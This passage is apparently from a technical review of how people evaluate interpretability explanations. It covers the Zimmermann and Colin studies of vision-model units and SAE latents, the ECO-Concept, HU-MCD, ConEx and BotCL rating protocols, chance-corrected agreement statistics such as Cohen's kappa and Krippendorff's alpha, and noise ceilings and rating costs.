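The score of about 80% measures how well people distinguish a unit's very strongest images from its very weakest. To test less extreme images, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 task on two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. They kept the same reference images but drew the new strongly activating photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from the corresponding percentile at the bottom.

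Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, the 99th percentile, even though an image there still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. It kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With feature visualizations, accuracy was close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers didn't test them at lower percentiles because people had scored fairly low with them even on the easy task.

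This test would be unfair if a unit responded to wheels at its highest values and to something unrelated just below them. The reference images would then show only wheels, and people couldn't use them to predict the weaker responses. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units to check for this. They found a single smooth hump and concluded that the strongest images and the slightly weaker ones probably reflect the same behaviour.

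This is weak evidence, because the plots show only how often each activation value occurs. Wheels and some other content could produce overlapping ranges of values and still leave a smooth curve. Paulo and Belrose found that texts that weakly activated an SAE latent in a language model often differed in content from those that strongly activated it, which suggests that this is a real possibility. GoogLeNet also wasn't one of the two models in the harder test.

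Either explanation points to a weakness in displays of top-activating examples. If the content is the same throughout, people failed to recognise it in images that activate the unit slightly less. If the content changes, the display left out part of what the unit responds to. The units that people predicted best on the easy task also didn't necessarily stay predictable on the harder one.

### Getting the answer by elimination

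The participants in 2020 who had chosen "the other one" had found a shortcut, but nobody measured how much it helped until some years later. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the weak images clearly share a theme, corn. If one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can infer that the other is the answer without knowing what the strong images have in common.

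To measure the effect, they replaced the strong reference images with images from the exact middle of the unit's ranking of 50,000 images and kept the weak ones. People could no longer see what activates the unit, so they would score 50% if the task measured only their understanding of that. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people; 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 trials with 46 people; 51.3% to 55.9%). In 2020, people shown no reference images had scored close to 50%, though for a different network, so the extra points probably came from the weak images.

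The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, more than twice the difference between the models' scores in the 2023 study (83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32). When Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score, ResNet-50 is left with 23 points and ViT-B/32 with about 27, so the ranking reverses.

But the reversal depends on subtracting. A model with a higher baseline has less room above it, and the adjustment for guessing takes this into account. With the baselines as the guessing rates, it gives

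$$k_{\text{ResNet-50}} = \frac{0.83 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.575, \qquad k_{\text{ViT-B/32}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} = 0.569,$$

which is practically a tie. So the control is good evidence that the original three-point lead meant nothing, and poor evidence that the vision transformer is easier to interpret. The other seven models from 2023 had no such control. Their exact order is therefore uncertain too, but it would take large differences in their baselines to hide a strong benefit from scale.

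Elimination is a legitimate use of limited knowledge about a unit. Someone who knows that corn gives a unit its lowest values can make some correct predictions, but would have no idea whether the unit responds to a single photograph without corn in it.

### Pointing to a concept and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that have no answer options, so people cannot succeed by elimination. In both, people first see a feature visualization, nine top-activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph. In the first task, they then click where they expect the concept to appear in a new photograph, which measures *localizability*. In the second, they write a short description of the concept and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, which measures *semanticity*.

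The earlier work, including an automated version of the two-choice task from 2024, used individual neurons or channels, which often mix several concepts. Colin and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each of six vision transformers and had people judge its latents. To get comparable latents, they used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and selected the three latents that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph.

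This gave 1,677 clicking trials per model, spread over 545 to 1,305 different latents. Most latents therefore had too few clicks to say much about any one of them. The researchers chose this design to compare whole models, and because a pilot study had suggested that adding latents helps more than repeating trials. The analysis covers about 13,400 of more than 15,000 responses, from the 377 participants who passed the checks.

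To mark a click, the researchers computed a heatmap for the new photograph with a method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the latent's response changes. They then found the click's percentile, meaning the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values. Raw percentiles are hard to compare, because some latents respond to one small spot and others to half the image. So the score is anchored to the heatmap's average value. If $p$ is the percentile of the click and $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the average value, the score is

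$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the average value is at percentile 0.70, so that 70% of the pixels are below average. A click at percentile 0.85 is halfway between the average and the top, so it scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.30 = 0.75$. A click at percentile 0.35 is halfway between the bottom and the average, so it scores 0.25.

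Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicks at random won't usually average 0.5. In this example, 70% of random clicks would fall below the average and score a mean of 0.25, and the other 30% would score a mean of 0.75, giving 0.40 overall. If the hot area were smaller, with the average at percentile 0.90, random clicking would score 0.30. So the guessing level still varies between latents, although less obviously than before. This variation lowers the scores of latents with small hot areas, so it can't explain the study's finding that models with more concentrated activation scored higher.

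A bigger worry is that people might click on the main object without having learned anything from the examples. The study used the latents that mattered most for classifying the photographs, so many of them probably respond to the main object. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, a rule based on the main object did nearly as well as people with reference images. A group of participants who clicked without seeing any examples would show how well this strategy works, but the study doesn't report one, which is surprising after such a careful control on the older task.

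The researchers scored descriptions of about 300 latents per model with two automatic measures. The first, *plausibility*, uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches small crops around the most responsive spot in each of the nine photographs. Despite its name, it does not measure how convincing people find the description. The scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with another latent's images scores 0.19 on average. The second, *agreement*, measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are.

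### Results for six models

Two of the models, ViT-B and ViT-S, are supervised, meaning that they learned from labelled images. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all the same size. The remaining four are *foundation models*, trained for general use on many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The table gives each model's median scores, its average confidence rating, and a second set of click scores that uses a different heatmap method, HSIC.

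| Model | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

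All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. They suggest that these models may have developed features that work well for the task but are hard for people to understand. The study cannot distinguish such features from ones that people could learn with more than nine examples and some feedback, as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's plans.

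The conclusion is also broader than the evidence, since there is only one supervised model of the same size. The differences from ViT-B are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but those tests treat latents or responses, rather than models, as the sample. They are good evidence that ViT-B differs from these four models, but much weaker evidence that supervised models differ from foundation models in general. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, was not meaningfully better than CLIP or DINOv3 at the clicking task.

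The heatmaps add further doubt because they only estimate where a latent responds. When the researchers rescored the same clicks against the HSIC heatmaps, every model's score fell, and ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 0.063 to 0.014. ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The overall ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.714, p = 0.111), with DINOv2 and SigLIP still at the bottom. ViT-B's lead over those two therefore looks reliable, but its lead over CLIP and DINOv3 in the clicking task could come from the choice of heatmap.

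The descriptions don't depend on heatmaps in the same way, and they also favour the supervised models. When six other image–text models replace CLIP in scoring the descriptions, all six rank ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the five models of equal size. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one scoring model, though all of these scorers could be biased towards simple object names.

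Such a preference would matter because the choice of images may have favoured the supervised models. The study takes its latents, example photographs and test photographs from ImageNet, and supervised vision models usually learn from ImageNet's categories or similar ones. A latent that follows one of those categories would come with nine pictures of the same kind of object, which makes it easy to name and find. A foundation model might have equally clear latents for things that ImageNet seldom shows. Colin and colleagues mention training data as a factor they didn't examine.

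Studying only the last layer could add to this advantage. In a supervised classifier, that layer feeds directly into the category labels, so it is likely to be organised by nameable categories. Earlier layers might give a different ranking. Using the last layer probably didn't put CLIP at a disadvantage, however, because people in the 2023 study found the later layers of CLIP-trained models easier to predict than the earlier ones.

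The autoencoders seem to be a smaller problem. When they were retrained from a different random starting point, only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the new set, compared with 80% for ViT-B. But keeping only the matched latents changed no model's click score by more than 0.033, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models.

People's confidence was a poor guide to these results. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence of the six models, although it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the models, confidence was only weakly correlated with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). The average confidence ratings differ by just 0.3 on a five-point scale, so the order of the models by confidence is uncertain, but people clearly weren't less confident about the models they understood less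 well.

This is compatible with the 2023 study, in which people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost all models, at least with photographs. Someone can know which of their answers about a model are guesses and still feel equally sure overall about two models that they understand unequally well. Confidence may therefore help to sort answers within a test, but a researcher who compares models by asking people how well they understand each one's concepts could easily pick the less understandable one.

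### Capability, locality and human similarity judgements

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that go with high interpretability scores, and found no significant correlation with performance at classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions, or telling which parts belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

With six models, however, a correlation must be at least about 0.81 in magnitude to meet the usual threshold for significance. The correlations with classification were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those with labelling regions were between −0.54 and −0.77. These figures are equally compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to interpret. The study supports the weaker claim that people shouldn't expect interpretability to improve automatically with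 capability, as the 2023 results for nine models also suggested.

*Locality* was the best predictor. It measures how far a latent's heatmap is concentrated in a small part of the image, using a formula that gives 0 when every pixel has the same value and 1 when a single pixel has all of it. For $n$ pixels with values $\mathbf{x}$,

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

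where $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a tiny heatmap of four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give about 0.59, and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1.

Averaged over each model's latents, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This may be because a small highlighted spot shows people exactly what to look at, while a large one leaves them guessing what everything inside it has in common. But locality and the click scores both come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE produces blurry heatmaps for a model, that model will appear less local and people will also have a harder time clicking in the right place. The correlation with agreement is less exposed to this problem because the agreement score compares only the descriptions,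 though the people who wrote them had seen the heatmaps.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated activation and people's accuracy. They compared units within each model, whereas the 2026 analysis compares averages across models, and a pattern across models needn't hold within any of them. Their participants also saw no heatmaps and didn't have to judge where a unit responds. Concentrated activation may therefore help people mainly when they can see a heatmap.

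The last set of comparisons tested whether models that match human similarity judgements also have latents that people understand. Researchers collect these judgements by asking people, for example, which of three images is the odd one out. The judgements can be coarse, concerning broad categories (whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass), or fine, concerning details (how alike two species of butterfly look).

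For coarse judgements in a dataset called THINGS, models that agreed more with people appeared to have more interpretable latents, with correlations of about 0.85 for all three interpretability scores. In a second dataset, Levels, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. For fine judgements, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.26. Colin and colleagues infer that sorting the world into the same broad categories as people do makes a model's latents understandable, and that matching people's perception of fine detail doesn't help.

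This fits with how people describe concepts, since they mostly use category names. But the statistical evidence is weak. The paper's main text reports 27 correlations between the interpretability scores and other properties of the same six models. Six are significant at the 5% level, when one or two would be expected by chance. The 27 aren't independent, because the three interpretability scores rise and fall together, so one chance correlation can produce three significant results. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility (p < 0.001) would clearly survive a strict correction for the number of tests. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that with six models they can't separate locality from coarse similarity, as the two may go together.

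DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score is 0.086 higher than DINOv2's, or 0.075 higher with the HSIC heatmaps. We would expect this if locality makes latents easier to understand, but the two models also differ in other ways. A better test would train the same model with and without the part of the objective that favours local features, then test both versions on people who don't know which is which.

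## Rating and naming concepts, and calculating agreement between people

Researchers can check a click, or a choice between two photographs, against the unit's recorded response. They can't check a concept's name or a rating of its clarity this way, so they compare different people's answers. If several people independently call a concept clear, or give it the same name, that supports the claim that the concept is coherent. The strength of that support depends on how often they would have agreed anyway.

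### Asking for ratings

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, used a questionnaire to compare four ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers. Their own method, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts for a task such as judging beer reviews, and predicts the verdict only from how strongly each concept is present. For each concept, raters saw the three texts that activated it most, with the active words highlighted, and a short summary that a language model had written. They then answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

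- Consistency: do the highlighted parts have a consistent meaning?
- Clarity: is that meaning clear and easy to identify?
- Task relevance: is the concept related to the task?
- Comprehensibility: is the concept easy for people to understand?

The study had 42 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and three of them answered each question. ECO-Concept got the highest average rating on all four questions in all seven tasks. Three of the questions ask nearly the same thing, so the four ratings are not four separate pieces of evidence.

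The same people also did an intruder test with four texts. ECO-Concept came first on every task, with 70% to 90% of answers correct, compared with 25% for guessing. The ratings therefore agreed with the results of a test that has right answers, although on one task, spotting false news on Twitter, ECO-Concept beat the next method by only one answer in 60.

Including a summary weakens the rating task. Someone who has just read "complaints about flat beer" will look for them in the three texts and may well find them, so the ratings apply to the examples and the summary together. The other methods' concepts also had summaries, which the language model wrote from the same instructions. But Sun and colleagues had trained ECO-Concept to learn concepts that a language model could summarise and then find in new texts. That is a reasonable way to make concepts understandable, but it gives ECO-Concept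 an advantage in a test that includes the summary.

Task relevance scores are easy to misread as evidence that the classifier uses a concept. A rater can tell whether flat beer should matter to a reviewer, but not whether it mattered to the classifier, so a high score is evidence only that the concept is plausible.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) handles names more carefully. Participants saw a unit's twelve top-activating images with its assigned name, and separately rated the consistency of the images and the accuracy of the name from 1 to 5. They first saw worked examples, including one in which images with no visible theme had the name "specified". The sample answer was that the images were inconsistent and the question about the name did not apply. Without such an example, some participants would presumably give the name a low rating and others a middling one, and the average would mix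 the two.

### Matching, recognising and describing

Ratings can also fail to reflect large differences. The evidence comes from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a protocol that later studies reused. Participants see an image with one region highlighted, and five candidate concepts from the same class, each shown as a row of example images. They choose the concept the region belongs to and describe each candidate in one or two words. At the end, they rate the explanations.

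The study compared three ways of breaking a layer's activations into concepts: clustering, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF, the technique CRAFT later used) and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation). It recruited 157 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, people matched 74% of the regions correctly with NMF and 38% with PCA; guessing would give 20%. Yet their average confidence was 78% for both methods, and they rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 5 for NMF and 4.0 for PCA, a difference that could easily be chance. For a second network, Inception-V3, people were if anything more confident with PCA (76% against 69%), although they matched fewer regions correctly with it (40% against 63%). Confidence fell along with accuracy only for a network trained on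 bird photographs.

One possible reason is that each participant saw only one method and had nothing to compare it with. Each group also had only about 17 people. Ratings may work better when the same people judge several methods side by side. Still, the questionnaire alone would not have revealed a gap of 37 points. People matched PCA's concepts worst, yet those concepts kept the most information, in that they best reproduced the networks' predictions.

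Two recent studies used nearly the same protocol but showed every participant all the methods. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested HU-MCD, which cuts images into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects, and groups the pieces by the classifier's activations. They compared it with ACE and with MCD, an earlier method that finds concepts in the activations without cutting up the image. The 41 participants each did 15 trials, five per method, and also marked which candidate concepts they found recognisable.

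*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) had 58 participants. In its method, a language model lists the visible attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation tool finds the matching regions in photographs. The average activations of those regions define the concept's direction.

To compare the descriptions, both studies turned each one into a vector with GloVe, a 2014 system that gives words similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts. The similarity of two descriptions $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and a concept's score is the average over all pairs of its $n$ participants:

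$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

| Method | Participants | Matched correctly | Recognisable | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 41 | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 41 | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 41 | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
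| ConEx | 58 | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58 | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 58 | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The last column compares descriptions of different concepts from one class. Both papers call this "intra-concept" similarity, which is confusing because it should be low. A similarity of 0.41 is hard to interpret without this comparison. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, so even opposites such as "black" and "white" come out as similar, and people describing different parts of the same dog will use related words. For MCD in the first study, descriptions of the same concept were only 0.03 more similar than descriptions of different concepts. For HU-MCD, the difference was 0.21.

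MCD's results also show why recognisability isn't enough. People recognised half of its concepts but matched less than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that the concepts MCD finds within a class look alike, so people can recognise each one but not tell them apart. When they counted only concepts a participant had described differently from the other candidates, the recognisable share was 38% for MCD and 61% for HU-MCD.

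The 20% guessing rate is for picking one candidate at random, but participants could choose up to three. If an answer counts as correct whenever it includes the right candidate, a person who picks three at random will be right 60% of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded everyone who scored below 20%, which also removed some honest people who found the task hard.

HU-MCD had 144 correct answers out of 205 and ACE had 88, a gap too large for these details to explain. It is less clear what we can conclude about the classifier. Grobrügge and colleagues credit HU-MCD's lead to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had drawn, so some of the agreement may come from how that model segments the image. ConEx has more help of this kind because it starts from words that people already use.

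The second study also has a problem with its statistics. It reports p = 0.028 for a 24-point difference between ACE and MCD in matching, with 58 participants. The first study reports almost the same value, 0.029, for a 12-point difference with 41 participants. A 24-point difference in a study of this size should give a p-value far below 0.001, so either the test was unusual or the table contains an error. ConEx's lead over MCD is large enough to be convincing without the p-values, but its lead over ACE is smaller than HU-MCD's was.

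That is partly because ACE did better, matching 58% instead of 43%. This 15-point difference arose because the two studies used different ImageNet classes and different people. Researchers therefore need to compare a new method with its rivals in the same study.

Elisha and colleagues also asked people to rate ConEx's sets of concepts for ten classes on a ten-point scale. The average ratings were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the set fitted the class. They did not collect ratings for another method, so we can't tell whether these scores are high, since people might give an 8 to any plausible list of a bird's features.

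### Choosing names from a list

An earlier study, *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), introduced BotCL, a classifier that discovers its own concepts during training and predicts the class from them. Participants saw the ten images that activated a concept most, with the active region highlighted, and described the concept using a fixed vocabulary instead of free text. For handwritten digits, they combined one of three positions with one of eight shapes, such as "lower" and "a circle". For birds, they had 30 terms in five groups: body part, colour, texture, action and background. Participants could choose "None of them" if they saw no consistent concept.

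The study used three scores. The concept discovery rate is the share of responses other than "None of them". Concept consistency measures how often pairs of participants chose the same term. Mutual information measures how similar the answers to different concepts were, so a lower value is better. In the two datasets, the discovery rates were 0.83 and 0.87, consistency was 0.58 and 0.53, and mutual information was 0.20 and 0.55.

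To put such numbers in context, *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* describes two extra sets of concepts. Twenty people judged them for digits and 30 for birds. For the hand-made set, the researchers picked a term from the vocabulary, chose ten images that showed it and marked the region by hand. In the random set, both the images and the highlighted regions were random. The hand-made set roughly indicates the best score possible with this vocabulary, and the random set shows how people score when there is nothing to find. BotCL scored close to the hand-made concepts. Few rating studies include both comparisons, although neither is difficult to prepare.

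Anyone who wants to reuse the consistency score should check its formula, which multiplies the agreement in each group of terms by

$$r_g = 1 - \frac{\eta'_g}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the number of pairs of participants. The supplement defines $\eta'_g$ as the number of pairs in which neither person chose "None of them". With that definition, a concept that everybody recognised would score zero. The researchers presumably meant to count the pairs who *both* chose "None of them", so that two people who see nothing get no credit for agreeing.

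Zhang and colleagues had decided against fixed lists two years earlier. They argued that someone who is unsure will pick the nearest term on the list, which makes the concept look clearer than it is. The "None of them" option reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In BotCL's bird study, the answers clustered on a few terms, such as "wing", "black" and "perching". Birds in photographs are often perching, so two people can agree on that word without noticing what distinguishes the concept.

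### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose two raters, A and B, each judge 100 concepts as clear or unclear:

| | B: clear | B: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A: unclear | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 concepts. But each of them says "clear" 90% of the time. If they handed out those answers without looking at the concepts, both would say "clear" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of them and both would say "unclear" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

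$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. It corrects for chance in the same way as the guessing-corrected scores for intruder tests, except that the chance level is calculated from how often the raters chose each category instead of from the number of options.

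The low value reflects a real failure to agree on which concepts are unclear. A and B agreed on only two of the 18 concepts that at least one of them called unclear. A researcher who wanted to discard the unclear concepts would get very different lists from the two raters.

Kappa also depends on the mix of concepts. If both raters had called 42 concepts "clear" and another 42 "unclear", with 8 disagreements in each direction as before, agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.68. These raters may be no more careful than the first pair, and may just have judged a more varied set of concepts. So kappas from studies with different mixes aren't comparable, and a paper that prints the full table of answers is more useful than one that gives either statistic alone.

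For ratings from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as being just as bad as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily. The usual quadratic version for a scale with $k$ points uses the weight $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2/(k-1)^2$ when one rater gives $i$ and the other gives $j$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

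Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items with ratings $i$ and $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. On a five-point scale, a difference of one point has 1/16 the weight of a difference of four.

The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. Suppose one rater gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and a more generous rater always gives one point more. They never agree, so percentage agreement is 0 and ordinary kappa is −0.23, yet their ratings are perfectly correlated. The average squared difference between their ratings is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is $1 - 1/3.5 \approx 0.71$. Correlation is the right statistic for finding the clearest concepts, because both raters put the concepts in the same order, but the raters will often disagree about which concepts score at least 4.

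Both kappas need the same two people to rate everything. In a study like ECO-Concept's, three people out of 42 answer each question, and they are a different three each time. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, and any of them may skip items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between answers about the same concept, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two answers in the whole study. For labels, a pair of answers counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical ratings, the squared difference can take the place of the 0 or 1. Here is a small invented example:

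| Concept | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | clear | clear |
| 2 | clear | clear | – |
| 3 | unclear | unclear | clear |
| 4 | unclear | – | unclear |
| 5 | clear | – | – |

Alpha leaves out concept 5 because it has only one answer, so there is no pair to compare. That leaves ten answers, six "clear" and four "unclear". The raters disagree only on concept 3, where two of the three pairs of answers differ. That concept has three of the ten answers, so $D_o = 0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$. Of the 45 pairs among the ten answers, $6 \times 4 = 24$ differ, so $D_e \approx 0.53$ and alpha is about 0.63. For the two raters and 100 concepts above, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa.

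### Two researchers and 40 latents

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used several of these statistics in a study of SAE latents from Gemma 2, a small language model. They built a program that describes what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a latent might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

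Two researchers experienced with SAEs independently judged the program's descriptions of 40 latents, without seeing the program's own scores. They rated the plausibility of each connection from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. They also labelled the relation as Equivalent (the input and output express the same concept), Shift (they express different concepts with an understandable link) or Break (no coherent link).

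| Judgement | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility from 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | weighted kappa 0.841 |
| Pass or fail | 92.5% | kappa 0.826 |
| Relation label | 70.0% | kappa 0.576 |

By the formula for kappa, these figures imply chance agreement of about 57% for passing and 29% for the labels. Two people who use three labels in the same proportions will agree by chance at least a third of the time, so the researchers must have used the labels in different proportions. Perhaps one of them was more likely to call a relation Equivalent when the other called it a Shift. Clearer instructions could reduce that kind of disagreement, so the 0.576 partly reflects the definitions of the labels.

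With only 40 latents, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.10. The true kappa for the labels could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, so the study can't show exactly how much harder labelling is than passing.

Liu and colleagues deliberately included latents with low, middle and high scores, which also helped raise kappa by keeping chance agreement down. If each researcher had passed 95% of the latents, three disagreements in 40 would have produced a kappa of only about 0.2. Spreading the sample across scores is good practice because it tests whether raters can tell good explanations from bad ones, but the resulting kappa would not carry over to latents picked at random.

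This agreement is only about whether an explanation is plausible. The researchers saw evidence from an intervention that amplified the latent, so their judgement was better informed than one based on top-activating examples alone. But two specialists in the same small field are also likely to share assumptions about what a latent should do, and we can't tell from a high kappa whether they agree because of those assumptions or because of shared knowledge.

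### Random error and the noise ceiling

Studies often use human scores as a standard for judging something else, such as an automatic measure of how understandable a unit is. If the human scores contain random error, the measure can't match them perfectly. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation with the human scores that any predictor could reach.

In the 2023 study of nine vision models, 30 people judged each unit, which gave a score of 80% a standard error of about seven points:

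$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

assuming that their answers are independent. Another 30 people could easily score the same unit at 73% or 87%.

Now suppose that the scores of all the units in a model have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variance is 0.0100, and random error accounts for about 0.0053 of it. The remaining 0.0047 reflects real differences between units, so the reliability of the scores is 0.47. The noise ceiling is the square root of that:

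$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0100 - 0.0053}{0.0100}} \approx 0.68$$

A correlation of 0.6 between a measure and these scores is almost the maximum possible, even though it looks mediocre. With 120 people per unit, the error variance would fall to a quarter of its current value and the maximum possible correlation would rise to about 0.88. Without this calculation, researchers might spend months improving a measure when they need ratings from more people.

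Ratings have no right answers to measure error against, so researchers can instead estimate their reliability from how well raters agree. They split the raters into two random halves, average each half's ratings of every concept, and correlate the two sets of averages. If the correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full group is $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.5 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.67 and a noise ceiling of 0.82.

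Split-half correlation only accounts for errors that differ from person to person. If everyone makes the same mistake about a concept, both halves of the group will make it too. This raises the correlation between them and makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

### Who rates, what they see and what it costs

The people in these studies are mostly crowd workers without special training. Grobrügge and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 68 years old and earned £3 for about half an hour, plus 3 pence for each correct match. Zhang and colleagues paid $5, plus $1 for high accuracy. Bonuses like these reward attention, but they only work when a task has right answers. Sun and colleagues asked for opinions, so they paid their raters a flat $10.50 an hour and made them pass a screening test first.

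Rating every concept can be expensive, so researchers select which ones to show people, and the selection affects the scores. One SAE in the FaCT study had 16,384 latents. Having three people spend a minute each on every latent, at $10.50 an hour, would take 819 hours and cost about $8,600 before the website's fees. In BotCL's study of digits, 12 of the 20 concepts never activated, and participants saw only the other eight. Zhang and colleagues showed the five concepts with the most weight in each class. *Discover-then-Name* sorted its units by how well their names fitted them before choosing, so that the selection would cover the whole range.

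The choice of inputs matters even more. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description is to show crowd workers highly activating inputs and ask whether the description fits. The score is the fraction of these inputs that the description fits, so a broad description such as "animal" can score as well as a narrower one such as "pet".

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead tried to estimate whether a description fits a neuron's activations across all inputs. This is a better question, but it makes raters' mistakes much more damaging. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 random photographs contain a wheel, and raters give the wrong answer 5% of the time. They will correctly say "wheel" for 19 photographs and wrongly say it for 49 of the other 980. Nearly three quarters of the "wheel" answers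 are then mistakes, even though the raters are 95% accurate, so a correct description of the neuron would match these answers very poorly.

Asking more people about each photograph helps, but it multiplies the cost. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings with a Bayesian method, which starts from how likely an answer is before anyone has looked and updates that with each rating. This cut the number of ratings they needed for the same accuracy by a further factor of about five. In the invented example, a photograph has a 2% chance of containing a wheel before anyone rates it. After one "wheel" answer, the chance is

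$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28.$$

After two "yes" answers, the chance that the photograph shows a wheel is 88%, and after three it is 99%. A simple count of votes would have accepted the first "yes" as true. A single "no" lowers the chance to about 0.1%, so it is worth paying for a second opinion mainly on photographs that got a "yes".

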